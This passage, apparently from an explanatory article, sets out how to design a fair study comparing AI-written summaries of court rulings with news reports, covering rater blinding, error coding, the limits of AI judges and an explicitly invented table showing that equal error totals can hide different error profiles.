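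The AI and the reporters should have the same access to the syllabus, and the researcher should check whether the reporters copied from it. Heddaya and colleagues dropped the website Justia's summaries from their comparison after finding that much of the text was copied from the official syllabuses. Testing a news story copied in the same way would mostly measure the accuracy of the Court's staff.

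If a news report devotes 300 words to a ruling and 500 to reactions from politicians, the AI summary should be about 300 words long. Raters should compare the summary only with the part about the ruling, because they can't use the judgment to check whether the reporter quoted the politicians correctly. If the summary is too long, the researcher should ask for a new one, because cutting sentences could remove an attribution and create an error the model didn't make.

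The researcher should record how long after the ruling each news report appeared and analyze stories from the first hour separately. Combining them with stories from the next day would hide the effect of haste.

Removing bylines, logos and formatting helps blind raters to authorship, but they may still recognize AI writing. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists choosing between one human and three AI summaries correctly identified the human one in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with about 25% expected from guessing. One clue was that some AI summaries described themselves as a systematic review. The raters' guesses about authorship at the end of the study are therefore especially important. If raters found more errors in texts they believed were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them, that would suggest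 bias.

*Coding.* Trained people should apply the six questions to every statement and put outside background in its separate group. An automated checker can suggest passages for them to examine, but it shouldn't decide whether the AI or the reporters did better. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, while an AI judge rated those drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Yet the AI judges in the study by Liu and colleagues preferred human summaries even more strongly than the human raters did. Neither result predicts the other, so a researcher who uses a checker has to measure its accuracy on human and AI texts separately.

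### The same total with different errors

Suppose the researcher collects one news report and one AI summary for each of 200 rulings. The following counts are invented, and to keep the example simple, each faulty statement fails on only one question.

| Fails on | News reports | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Content: wrong name, date or number | 17 | 4 |
| Content: other unsupported material | 2 | 4 |
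| Speaker | 4 | 13 |
| Legal status | 3 | 9 |
| Stage and outcome | 5 | 2 |
| Limits | 5 | 6 |
| Omission | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Speaker and legal status account for 22 of the model's 40 errors (55%) but only seven of the reporters' (18%). Publishing only the totals would hide this difference and make the reporters and the model look equally accurate. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 40% to 69% for the model and 9% to 32% for the reporters, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the errors are independent. The evidence would be much weaker if the model had made most of its 22 errors in two or three summaries, by mistaking a dissent for the majority opinion. The difference in outcome errors, five against two, is too small to support any conclusion.

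These profiles would require different kinds of editing. An editor who checked every name, date and number would remove 17 of the reporters' 40 errors but only four of the model's. To catch most of the model's errors, the editor would have to find each claim in the judgment and check who was making it. That takes longer, and an editor used to correcting reporters' work might not think to do it.

To cover newsrooms that draft stories with AI, the study would need a third group, in which reporters edit AI summaries before publication. The Australian trial didn't test this, as the economist Emmanuelle Walkowiak told Information Age. Reporters might remove the model's attribution errors, or they might correct names and dates but miss a mistaken "the court said" because it reads naturally.
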